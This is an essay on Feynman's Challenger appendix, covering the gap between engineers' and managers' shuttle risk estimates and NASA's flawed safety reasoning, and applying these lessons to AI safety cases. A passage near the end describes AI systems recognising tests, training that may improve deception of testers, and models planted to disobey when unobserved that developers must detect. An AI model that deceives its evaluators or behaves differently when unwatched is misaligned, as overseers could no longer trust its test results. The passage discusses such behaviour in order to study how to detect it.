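# Feynman's Challenger appendix and AI developers' estimates of their own risk

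## The 1-in-100 and 1-in-100,000 estimates and the shuttle's record

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a Nobel prize-winning physicist, served on the thirteen-member commission that President Reagan appointed to find the cause. He also examined how dangerous NASA had believed the shuttle to be. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman described the disagreement in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which the commission printed as Appendix F of its report. Writers on AI risk now cite the Challenger investigation when they discuss how AI companies judge the dangers of their own systems.

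At launch, a shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large external tank of liquid fuel, and two solid-fuel rocket boosters, one on each side of the tank. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint. Feynman (1987) explained that pressure inside the rocket bowed its wall outward and opened the joint slightly, so the rubber had to spring back within a fraction of a second to close the gap, and cold rubber springs back too slowly. Challenger launched at 29°F (about −2°C). The coldest earlier launch was at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol's engineers had advised against flying in anything colder, but their managers approved the launch under pressure from NASA. Hot gas leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster and burned a hole in the tank.

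William Rogers, a former secretary of state, chaired the inquiry, usually called the Rogers Commission. *Challenger calamity* (Goodwin, 1986) reports that the commission's members and staff interviewed more than 160 people and traced the accident to the booster joint and, behind that, to NASA's management and the financial and political pressures on the agency. Feynman became famous for a demonstration at a televised hearing, where he squeezed a piece of O-ring in a clamp, dunked it in iced water, and showed that the rubber stayed flat for several seconds after he took the clamp off. He did most of his work off camera, questioning engineers at NASA's centers to find out whether the weaknesses that had let the booster fail existed elsewhere in the shuttle program.

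In *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry*, Feynman (1988) says he sent the text to Al Keel, the commission's executive officer, who said he would show it to everybody. The commissioners Feynman later asked had not seen it. Goodwin reports that several members disliked its strong tone, but others persuaded Rogers to print it as an appendix. Feynman then threatened to take his name off the main report unless the commission printed the appendix without further cuts and dropped a late recommendation that the government continue to support NASA. The members had never discussed that recommendation in a meeting. The commission turned it into a milder closing thought, and Feynman signed. The figures in Appendix F therefore rest on one member's inquiries, including some informal interviews, and the commission as a whole never adopted them.

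### The booster estimates

The higher figure, 1 in 100, comes largely from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer. He had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground controllers could destroy it if it was falling toward a city. He counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25.

Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, because this count included the first few flights of new designs, when engineers are still finding their mistakes. Special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable with the technology of the day. These figures are for a single rocket, and a shuttle needed both of its boosters to work, which doubles the risk of a booster failure on each flight. At 1 in 100 per booster, booster failures alone would destroy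 a shuttle about once in 50 flights. An estimate of 1 in 100 for the whole vehicle was therefore fairly optimistic by Feynman's own reasoning, since it required each booster to fail no more than once in 200 flights and nothing else to fail at all.

Ullian estimated the probability of failure at about 1 in 100, which he considered high enough to justify the charges. NASA officials replied that the shuttle didn't need them because the probability was 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect only one accident.

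NASA made its case in a February 1985 study. The shuttle was due to launch planetary probes that used plutonium to generate electricity, and the agency had to consider what would happen if an accident scattered it. NASA set aside the record of earlier rockets, arguing that they had carried no people. Since the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA also wrote that crewed programs used engineering judgment where uncrewed ones used numerical probabilities, and cited the high success rate of past crewed flights in support. Feynman found this inconsistent, since NASA had just refused to count the record of earlier rockets. He also asked why, if judgment was to replace statistics, the engineers' judgment differed so much from the managers'.

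NASA's argument has some merit, because a rocket that carries people does get more care. Feynman allowed for this by moving from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100, a factor of four, whereas NASA's figure implied a factor of 4,000. NASA could not have afforded enough flights to confirm that figure. A true risk of 1 in 100,000 would produce only an unbroken run of successes, but a much larger risk would lead to near failures early on, and the shuttle had already had some.

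The 1 in 100,000 figure didn't come from a calculation either. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, reports that an internal safety analysis at NASA's Johnson Space Center assigned this probability to a booster failure. This was very likely the same 1985 study, which came from that center. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, write that NASA's experts supplied the booster figure without any formal analysis of the system, and that people at NASA casually quoted chances of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, sometimes for one subsystem and sometimes for an entire mission. This makes Feynman's comparison a little less clear. Analysts who combined such component figures before the accident estimated the risk for the whole shuttle at one in several thousand, which is tens of times lower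 than 1 in 100, rather than a thousand times lower.

### The engine estimates

For the three main engines, which burned the liquid fuel in the tank, Feynman did the arithmetic himself. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission. By 1986 the engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, the equivalent of 500 missions by a single engine, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Dividing 16 by 500 gives about 1 in 31, but Feynman did not use that rate, because 13 of the failures had come in the first 125,000 seconds and only three in the second. Engineers had evidently cured many of the early faults. He guessed instead that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise:

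1 surprise ÷ (250,000 seconds ÷ 500 seconds per mission) = 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

With three engines, this would be 3 in 500. But some failures would stay inside one engine, and the shuttle could abort its mission on the other two, so he settled on 1 in 500 for the whole flight. He meant this as a minimum. It covered only undiscovered faults, so known but unsolved problems would add to the risk. It also assumed that the engines would keep improving. If failures had continued at the rate of the latest 125,000 seconds, there would have been six in the next 250,000 seconds, or about 1 in 83 per engine per mission.

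Feynman then listed what other people believed about the engines.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure due to the engines, per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers disagreed with one another. Rocketdyne's engineers put the risk ten times higher than NASA's management did, but more than thirty times lower than the engineers at Marshall, the center that oversaw the engines. The estimates therefore don't divide simply between honest engineers and deluded managers. They fit somewhat better with the idea that people with less at stake in the engine gave higher estimates, since the independent consultant gave the highest. Feynman did not draw that conclusion, and four opinions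 cannot establish it.

Feynman got some of these opinions at a meeting at Marshall that he described in both of his later accounts. After two hours, engineers and managers had taken him through 20 pages of a 123-page presentation on the engines. To save time, he asked whether the two groups differed about the engines as they had about the boosters. A middle manager named Lovingood said no, adding that he had trained as an engineer. Feynman handed out paper and asked each person to write down the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail.

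Three engineers wrote answers that amounted to about 1 in 200, expressed in various technical forms. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify the probability, and that reliability came from studies, checks and experience. Feynman told him that he had "weaseled" and asked how confident he was. By Feynman's account, Lovingood said 100 percent, then "minus epsilon", a mathematical term for a very small amount. When Feynman asked how large epsilon was, Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

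The story is the best-known evidence for the two figures, but it is thin because only four people answered and Feynman's accounts give only his side of the conversation. Both the 1988 version and the earlier lecture give the engineers' figure as 1 in 200, while Appendix F gives 1 in 300 for the engineers at Marshall. The manager's first answer may be more revealing than his number, since he did not think of reliability as a number until Feynman insisted, and the number he then gave was already circulating at NASA.

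### Risk studies before the accident

Engineers could replace such guesses with a probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts break a machine into its components, use data from tests or similar equipment to estimate how often each one fails, work out which combinations of failures would destroy the machine, and add up the chances of those combinations. The method is most useful when the whole machine has run too few times for analysts to estimate the risk from its record alone.

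NASA had tried numerical risk analysis and abandoned it. During the Apollo Moon program, one such analysis put the chance of success below 5 percent. The agency's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Jones regards this decision as the fundamental cause of the Challenger accident, because NASA then designed a shuttle that had no crew escape system and placed the crew beside the rockets instead of above them, and never measured how these choices affected the risk. Paté-Cornell and Dillon are more sympathetic to the skeptics. The Apollo analysts had used a pessimistic value for every subsystem, and the resulting estimate of success was so low that the flights contradicted it, which discredited the method.

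NASA's engineers instead listed the ways each part could break and marked as critical every part whose failure alone would destroy the shuttle. The list showed where the weak points were but contained no probabilities, so nobody could have used it to judge whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 was nearer the truth. It was also incomplete. When NASA and its contractors reviewed it after the accident, the number of critical items rose from 2,369 to 4,686.

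NASA had to obtain some numbers anyway for the plutonium missions, and Jones counts three studies. The first found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force criticized this as an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction" and said the boosters' record suggested a rate of around 1 in 100. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) charts two early estimates for the shuttle. The Wiggins analysis ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the same values NASA had assumed for the boosters. The Weatherwax analysis, which NASA had before it lost a shuttle, gave 1 in 35, a higher risk than NASA's engineers estimated.

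### The flight record and NASA's later figures

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. It lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on 1 February 2003, after insulating foam from the external tank punctured Columbia's wing.

If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39 percent. Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and at the usual 95 percent confidence level the record is consistent with anything from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 560. That range excludes both 1 in 100,000 and the early studies' estimate of one in several thousand. But the disagreement about the engines can't be resolved from the record, because the engines never destroyed a shuttle, and 135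 flights without such a loss are likely whether the true risk was 1 in 300 or 1 in 100,000.

NASA took up probabilistic risk assessment after 1986, and its first figures were within the engineers' range. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report a median of 1 in 78 from a study of the ascent alone, required for the launch of the Galileo probe, and a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 from the first attempt at a comprehensive assessment, in 1995. The estimated risk then drifted downward, to 1 in 234 in a limited study in 1998. *The Improbability Scale* (Ritchie 2005) quotes a speech from October 2000 in which NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, spoke of a risk of 1 in 200 and hoped to reduce it to 1 in 10,000 and eventually 1 in 1,000,000. After Columbia the official estimate was higher, and CBS News gave it as 1 in 100 before the flight of July 2006.

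As the shuttle program was ending, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model, which drew on thirty years of flights, to estimate how dangerous selected earlier launches had been. Benjamin and colleagues give the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 in the years before Challenger. A news report excerpted by collectSPACE has slightly different numbers, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did. Hamlin also found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources, and that it fell substantially only after each accident. At times it rose. By Hamlin's analysis, a 1998 change in how NASA applied the tank's foam increased the risk by about 80 percent, in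 the same year as the estimate of 1 in 234.

On this evidence, even the 1-in-100 estimate was too low by a factor of about ten for the early flights that Feynman was writing about, and the managers' figure was too low by a factor of about ten thousand. Over the shuttle's whole career, 1 in 100 was roughly right, but only because NASA made the vehicle safer after each loss. The retrospective model may overstate the early risk, because it includes both accidents, and analysts who know how a machine failed will naturally rate that failure as likely.

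The engineers could hardly have calculated 1 in 10 at the time. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown, which implies that a careful study in January 1986 would have given a figure near 1 in 50. Analysts can only add up the failures they have thought of. Both shuttles were lost because one part damaged another. Booster gas struck Challenger's tank, and tank foam struck Columbia's wing. Tests of separate subsystems tend not to reveal such sequences. Benjamin and colleagues find a similar underestimate in nuclear power. The first full modern risk assessment of US reactors predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation, but the world's commercial reactors have had about one in 5,000.

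## How Feynman explained NASA's confidence

NASA's managers underestimated the risk by far more than overlooked failures could explain, and Feynman blamed the way NASA reasoned about evidence it already had. O-rings had come back from earlier flights with erosion (damage by hot gas) and signs of blow-by (hot gas leaking past the ring). Managers and engineers discussed the damage at Flight Readiness Reviews, the formal process for certifying a shuttle to fly, and each time they approved the next launch. In Appendix F, Feynman set out the faulty inferences behind those approvals and found similar ones in the engine program.

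### Safe flights as evidence of safety

In the simplest case, NASA inferred that because a shuttle had flown with damaged O-rings and come back, the next one could too. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The rings were not designed to erode, and nobody understood why the damage varied between flights and between joints, so nobody could rule out much worse damage next time.

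NASA had completed 24 flights without losing a shuttle before Challenger's last launch. If every flight carries the same independent risk, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is (1 − risk)²⁴.

| Risk of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The run of 24 safe flights was likely under either the engineers' or the managers' estimate, so it hardly helps to choose between them. Someone who thought the two equally plausible before the first flight should have given the managers' figure a probability of only 56 percent after the 24th. At 95 percent confidence, 24 safe flights rule out only risks above about 12 percent, or 1 in 8.5. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of flights. By the same rule, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to show that the risk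 was below 1 in 100,000. It had taken almost five years to fly 24, and at that pace 300,000 flights would have taken about 60,000 years.

The roulette comparison is slightly unfair to NASA. Unlike a player who knows the odds, NASA was uncertain of its own, so each safe return was weak evidence that they were not terrible. But the same flights also produced increasingly frequent signs of danger, which anyone who counted only lost shuttles was ignoring. The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986) tabulates every flight and lists damage or heat marks on the O-rings of the booster joints after two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15.

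### The safety factor and the erosion formula

When officials were deciding whether Challenger was safe to launch, they considered a January 1985 flight on which hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

Engineers use "safety factor" to mean spare strength. A bridge designed with a safety factor of three can carry three times the expected load before its beams crack or break. Feynman imagined a new bridge on which a beam cracked one-third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge would still be standing, but it would have no safety factor at all, because the design allowed for no cracks at that load. The design of the booster joint likewise allowed for no erosion. The ratio of the damage so far to the damage that would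 cause a failure also gave no information about how deep the next erosion might be.

NASA had already relied on a much thinner margin in 1984. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion would still seal. The Rogers Commission found that this difference was the basis for approving further flights. The ring might have survived deeper erosion, but the demonstrated margin was only about 5 percent of the calculated maximum.

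Calculations of erosion were nowhere near that accurate. Feynman first heard of the erosion model at an early briefing, where NASA showed him a page of recommendations. One item called the lack of a good second seal "most critical", and a later one said analysis showed it was safe to keep flying. When Feynman asked what analysis, he learned it was some kind of computer model. He did not believe a computer could predict how rubber would burn in such complicated conditions.

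In the model that he went on to examine, a jet of hot gas struck the ring. Engineers calculated the heat from reasonable physical laws, but they took the resulting damage from a formula fitted to data on a similar material:

erosion depth ∝ heat^0.58

Under this formula, doubling the heat deepens the erosion by about 50 percent. The exponent had no physical explanation and was chosen because it best fitted the data. Some data points were at twice the fitted curve and others at half, so real erosion could easily be twice the prediction. If Thiokol's calculated maximum of 0.090 inch was uncertain by the same factor, the true maximum could have been 0.18 inch, almost twice the depth in the laboratory test.

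The strength of the gas jet was also uncertain, because it depended on holes that formed in the putty shielding the rings. In 1984, after NASA had raised the pressure of its leak test, engineers at Marshall and Thiokol concluded that the test was probably making more of these holes. Blow-by showed that gas could get past a ring without first eroding all the way through it, and a formula for erosion depth did not cover that kind of failure. Feynman wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer", by which he meant that he objected less to fitting a curve to the data than to trusting the result.

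### The turbine-blade limit

Feynman then examined whether NASA had also relaxed its standards for the main engines. Makers of aircraft engines usually test materials and small parts first and work up to a complete engine. NASA had its engine designed and assembled all at once, so faults appeared late and were expensive to trace. One such fault was cracking in the turbine blades of the high-pressure fuel pump.

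NASA seems to have begun with a rule used by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft. The rule allows an engine to run for a given time only after two sample engines have each run twice that long without failing. NASA originally hoped to certify engines for 10 missions, which meant running each sample for the equivalent of 20. But mechanics replaced parts so often that few engines stayed the same for long. NASA therefore applied the rule to individual parts, and no longer insisted on 10 missions.

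Then inspectors found cracked blades. The FAA counts a crack as a failure because it can grow until the blade breaks. The earliest cracks turned up after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A limit in the spirit of the original rule would have been half that, about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375.

NASA defended its limit of 1,375 seconds by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking. Half of that is 1,900, so the limit looked cautious. Feynman replied that this was a single favorable sample, since two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. NASA had also quietly replaced a requirement of double the running time with one of equal time. Even 1,375 was too generous, because inspectors had last seen those blades free of cracks at 1,100 seconds and the cracks could have formed any time after that. Some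 later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Feynman noted that it was important to keep the limit high because one of Challenger's engines would be very close to it by the end of the flight.

NASA's last step was to stop counting cracks as failures and count only blades that broke completely. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. NASA treated cracking as a maintenance problem, and inspectors looked for cracked blades between flights and replaced them. Feynman conceded that this might be right, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades without any blade breaking. But by the calculation used above for the 24 flights, three successes rule out only failure rates above 63 percent.

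Each of these changes had an argument behind it, and Feynman thought the launch schedule explained why the arguments all favored looser standards. Engineers could not fix problems fast enough to meet the original, conservative standards and still launch on time, so people loosened the standards until they could certify the flights.

### The flight software

The shuttle's flight software group had not relaxed its standards. The program had more than 250,000 lines of code and controlled the whole ascent and most of the descent. Programmers checked each new line, then each section, and then the complete system. A separate verification group then took what Feynman called an "adversary attitude" toward the developers and tested the finished program as a customer would. These testers had found errors only about six times, and each time the developers studied how the error had arisen so that they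 could avoid similar mistakes.

Feynman was struck that the software group judged safety solely by the results of verification and was alarmed by a failure there even though it had harmed nobody. Booster officials, by contrast, had treated damage on actual flights as reassuring. Some managers wanted to cut the software tests because they were expensive and the program had been reliable for so long. Feynman opposed the cuts because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

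The example shows that NASA's budget and schedule did not make lower standards inevitable. But testing was easier for the software group, which could run a program until it failed without destroying anything, whereas a full booster test was slow and costly. NASA also did not hold connected equipment to the same standard. Some temperature sensors that fed data to the computers were still failing 18 months after engineers discovered the fault, and NASA flew them again even after two had failed at the same time and stopped a launch.

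### Feynman's explanations for the managers' figure

Feynman offered two explanations for why managers put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection in order to keep its funding. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean that they and their engineers barely communicated. He did not choose between them in Appendix F.

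Feynman later proposed a theory that combined the two. He suggested that NASA needed a new project after the Moon landings to keep its organization together, and that it won approval for the shuttle by exaggerating how cheaply and how often it would fly. Senior officials then preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties, because they could more easily be "honest" with Congress if they did not know. As evidence of poor communication, he pointed out that senior officials had told the commission they knew nothing about the seal problem, while he had learned of it at his first technical briefing, before he left for Washington. The theory is plausible, but he had no direct evidence of what those officials wanted to know. He admitted that many people had told him why it was wrong and that he could not remember their reasons.

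Whatever the motive, Feynman thought the most serious consequence of NASA's confidence was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as though the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of the seven people who died was Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. He ended Appendix F by urging NASA to be realistic about costs, schedules and the shuttle's weaknesses, even if the government then withdrew its support, because citizens needed honest information to decide how to spend their money. In the last sentence, he wrote that for a technology to succeed, "reality must take precedence over public relations, for nature cannot be fooled."

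### Vaughan's account

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), a summary of her research on the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had broken no rules and that nobody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Many readers of the Challenger inquiry had instead concluded that reckless managers overruled honest engineers. Vaughan herself began studying the case as an example of organizational misconduct but changed her mind after reading the records in the National Archives, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025).

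She called what had happened the normalization of deviance. When the booster team first saw a new kind of damage, it treated the damage as an increased risk. Engineers then analyzed the problem, found a local cause, made a repair, and concluded the risk was acceptable. The next few flights often came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When damage reappeared, the team judged it against its earlier conclusions, so it accepted a little more damage each time. Senior managers could not see this happening, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they depended on each team's summary of its own work.

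Vaughan's description of the night before the launch differs even more from the popular story. Thiokol's engineers did recommend a delay because of the cold, but all except one ended the teleconference expecting more damage to the rings rather than a catastrophe, and the one who feared a catastrophe did not speak. No one had plotted damage against temperature for all the earlier flights, as two of the commission's investigators did afterward. The commission's table shows damage or heat marks in the joints between booster segments on all four flights when the joints were colder than 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 19 warmer flights from which NASA recovered the boosters.

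Vaughan's account corrects the popular story most clearly on the role of the engineers. They helped produce the analysis that made erosion acceptable, and a Thiokol engineer wrote the 1982 justification for keeping the joint. But the Rogers Commission found that engineers at Marshall had objected to the joint from 1977 onward. In January 1978 they warned in a memo that a proper seal was mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". A year later they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" in a second memo, to which the commission found no reply.

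The claim that nobody broke the rules also needs some qualification. In December 1982, Marshall formally recognized that the second O-ring might not work as a backup, although NASA required one. The agency waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Officials signed the waiver but processed it outside the board that normally controlled such requirements. Even if this was permissible, it resembles what Feynman described in the engine program, where people met the standards by changing them.

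*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report on NASA's second shuttle loss, objects to Feynman's roulette comparison because a person playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff judged each launch to be safe. The objection is fair if the comparison is about what people believed. But Feynman himself wrote that officials "fooled themselves", and his argument was mainly about logic. A safe flight with a damaged ring is poor evidence that the next flight will be safe, however sincerely people believe otherwise. NASA's staff could have seen this without hindsight, because they knew at the time that the rings were not designed to erode.

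Vaughan's study also does not explain the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. She showed how one team came to accept damage to the O-rings, but the estimate did not come from that team's analysis, so Feynman's criticism of the figure still holds. The two accounts differ more in what they imply about prevention. Feynman asked officials to face reality, while Vaughan argued that if NASA punished or replaced individuals without changing their working conditions, their successors would be likely to make the same mistakes.

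### What the Columbia inquiry found

The loss of Columbia in 2003 gave some support to Vaughan's prediction. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had accepted falling foam in much the same way as it had accepted eroding O-rings. Between the two accidents, NASA flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle, which rules out only risks above about 1 in 30 per flight, and in 2001 one of its senior officials testified that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk "by more than a factor of five".

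The shuttle was not designed for either problem. But foam had struck the orbiter since the earliest flights, and because NASA already expected to replace damaged heat-shield tiles, it treated the strikes as maintenance. Staff labeled them "in-family", meaning within previous experience. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. NASA reasoned that the strike had done no serious harm, gave the problem a lower status than earlier foam losses, and postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight.

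When foam hit Columbia during launch, engineers asked for the Defense Department to take images of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could have done only with the images. Thiokol's engineers had been in a similar position in 1986, when NASA expected them to prove that a launch was unsafe. NASA also trusted a doubtful model again. The Columbia engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater and reported that its results were incomplete and uncertain. A manager thought the analysis was rigorous and left out the uncertainties when he briefed his superiors.

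Booster engineers left a record of mounting concern before Challenger, but the board found no similar record about foam before the Columbia accident. This difference counts against the simple story that engineers' warnings were ignored.

Vaughan worked on the board's staff and, according to *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA volume on the history of spaceflight, largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The board's report therefore doesn't independently confirm her theory. But the evidence about foam and the board's account of what happened to the reforms after Challenger don't depend on her interpretation. The Rogers Commission had recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, left each center in charge of its own safety staff, and later cut those staff to save money.

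## How writers on AI use the Challenger investigation

Writers on AI often mention Challenger, but few seem to cite the two estimates. Most rely on Vaughan's normalization of deviance or on Feynman's ice-water demonstration. *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today?* (Nautilus, 2026) pairs the demonstration with a 1974 speech in which Feynman warned scientists against fooling themselves, and argues that people should not mistake an AI system's impressive performance for understanding. The philosopher Huw Price does cite both estimates. So does *Nature Cannot Be Fooled*, an entry in the unsigned online glossary You On AI Field Guide. The entry also applies the closing line of Appendix F to AI.

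### Price's argument for a low bar

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and concentrate on present harms. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the night before Challenger's launch. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned in a memo six months earlier of "a catastrophe of the highest order". That night he and four colleagues argued for hours against launching before Thiokol's managers overruled them.

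This account is close to the popular story that Vaughan disputed, and it relies on what Boisjoly and a colleague told reporters after the accident. But Price's principle doesn't depend on how many engineers expected a catastrophe. Waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm, so even a small chance of losing seven people was a good reason to wait.

Price describes 1 in 100,000 as the risk NASA's managers aimed for, but in Appendix F, Feynman reported it as the risk they believed they had already achieved. If they had aimed for it and known they were falling short, their error would have been much less serious.

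Price suggests a stricter standard for AI, borrowed from airlines. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. Even at that level, the expected number of deaths would be 800 (8 billion people ÷ 10 million), compared with 0.07 for a shuttle with seven people aboard and a 1-in-100 chance of being lost.

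Price concedes that the two cases differ. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, whereas AI experts were warning about machines that nobody had yet built, and they disagreed with one another. NASA also had procedures for hearing such warnings, though those procedures failed. Price argues that the shuttle engineers' probabilities were more objective than AI researchers' only in degree, because nobody had run large statistical trials for Challenger either. This understates the engineers' evidence. Ullian's estimate started from nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and there is no comparable record for AI that exceeds human abilities. Challenger is therefore a reason to take expert warnings seriously, but not evidence for any particular estimate of AI risk.

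Price also considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost everything, since someone can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. He answers that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, gives an example from a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, published the essay.

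### Requiring developers to show that AI is safe

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes a different part of Appendix F, where Feynman wrote that erosion and blow-by were warnings that something was wrong. He added that avoiding catastrophe on earlier flights did not guarantee that the next would be safe unless people completely understood the problem. The paper argues that a poorly understood system is risky for that reason alone, and that AI developers should have to show that they understand theirs.

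Under the proposal, a developer would have to present a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. A regulator would choose the types of disaster to consider and set a risk limit for each. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas in January 1986 NASA expected Thiokol's engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe. The proposal's example limits are 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock and 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, which could lead to extinction.

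The second limit happens to be the figure NASA's managers gave for the shuttle. It is far stricter than NASA's current limit on the risk of killing a crew, which the MIRI essay gives as 1 in 270 per mission. But it is looser than the standard the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, when some scientists feared an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance of that was above 3 in a million.

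The proposed limit also has no time period or unit. If it applied separately to each new model and companies released 1,000 models, the combined chance of losing control would be about 1 percent.

It is hard to see how a developer could show that it had met the limit. The MIRI essay notes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure data, while AI companies have benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A developer could run the 300,000 trials that NASA could never have afforded, but even if none failed, they would show only that the model fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If people used the model a billion times and any failure could be catastrophic, keeping the total risk below 1 in 100,000 would require a failure rate below 1 in 100 trillion per use. Demonstrating that rate would take about 300 trillion trials without a failure.

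The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognize when someone is testing them. Training a model to pass a test for deception may make it honest, or it may make it better at deceiving the testers. The MIRI essay compares the second outcome to a refinery valve that has jammed unnoticed and fails in an emergency.

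Wasil and colleagues therefore want evidence besides test results. In one type of experiment, a novice helps train a model by rating its answers, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to please the novice. In another, testers give a developer perhaps 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, some of which the testers have trained to disobey when nobody is watching. The developer has to identify the disobedient ones by examining the models' internal workings. Even a perfect score on 100 models would rule out only error rates above about 3 percent. Wasil and colleagues also acknowledged in 2024 that research on the internals of models had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that there were few mathematical proofs of safety for the most advanced systems.

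Turning this evidence into a probability requires someone to judge how much each item reduces the risk. A developer that needs a figure below 1 in 100,000 to release its product has a reason to overestimate those reductions. NASA had a similar incentive when it assessed its missions carrying plutonium, and it assumed a booster failure rate far lower than the record showed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

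A safety case can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters, using the safety of particle colliders as their test case. When a report says that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they argue, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

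Suppose that a safety case puts the risk of losing control of an AI system at 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 percent chance of being unsound, and that the risk would then be 10 percent:

(0.00001 × 0.99) + (0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00101, or about 1 in 1,000.

The total risk is about a hundred times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A safety case that stated a lower risk would barely reduce the total, which would still be about 1 in 1,000 if the stated risk were one in a billion.

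A 1 percent chance of a serious mistake is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, about 1 to 2 percent of doses are wrong, even though staff have strong reasons to be careful.

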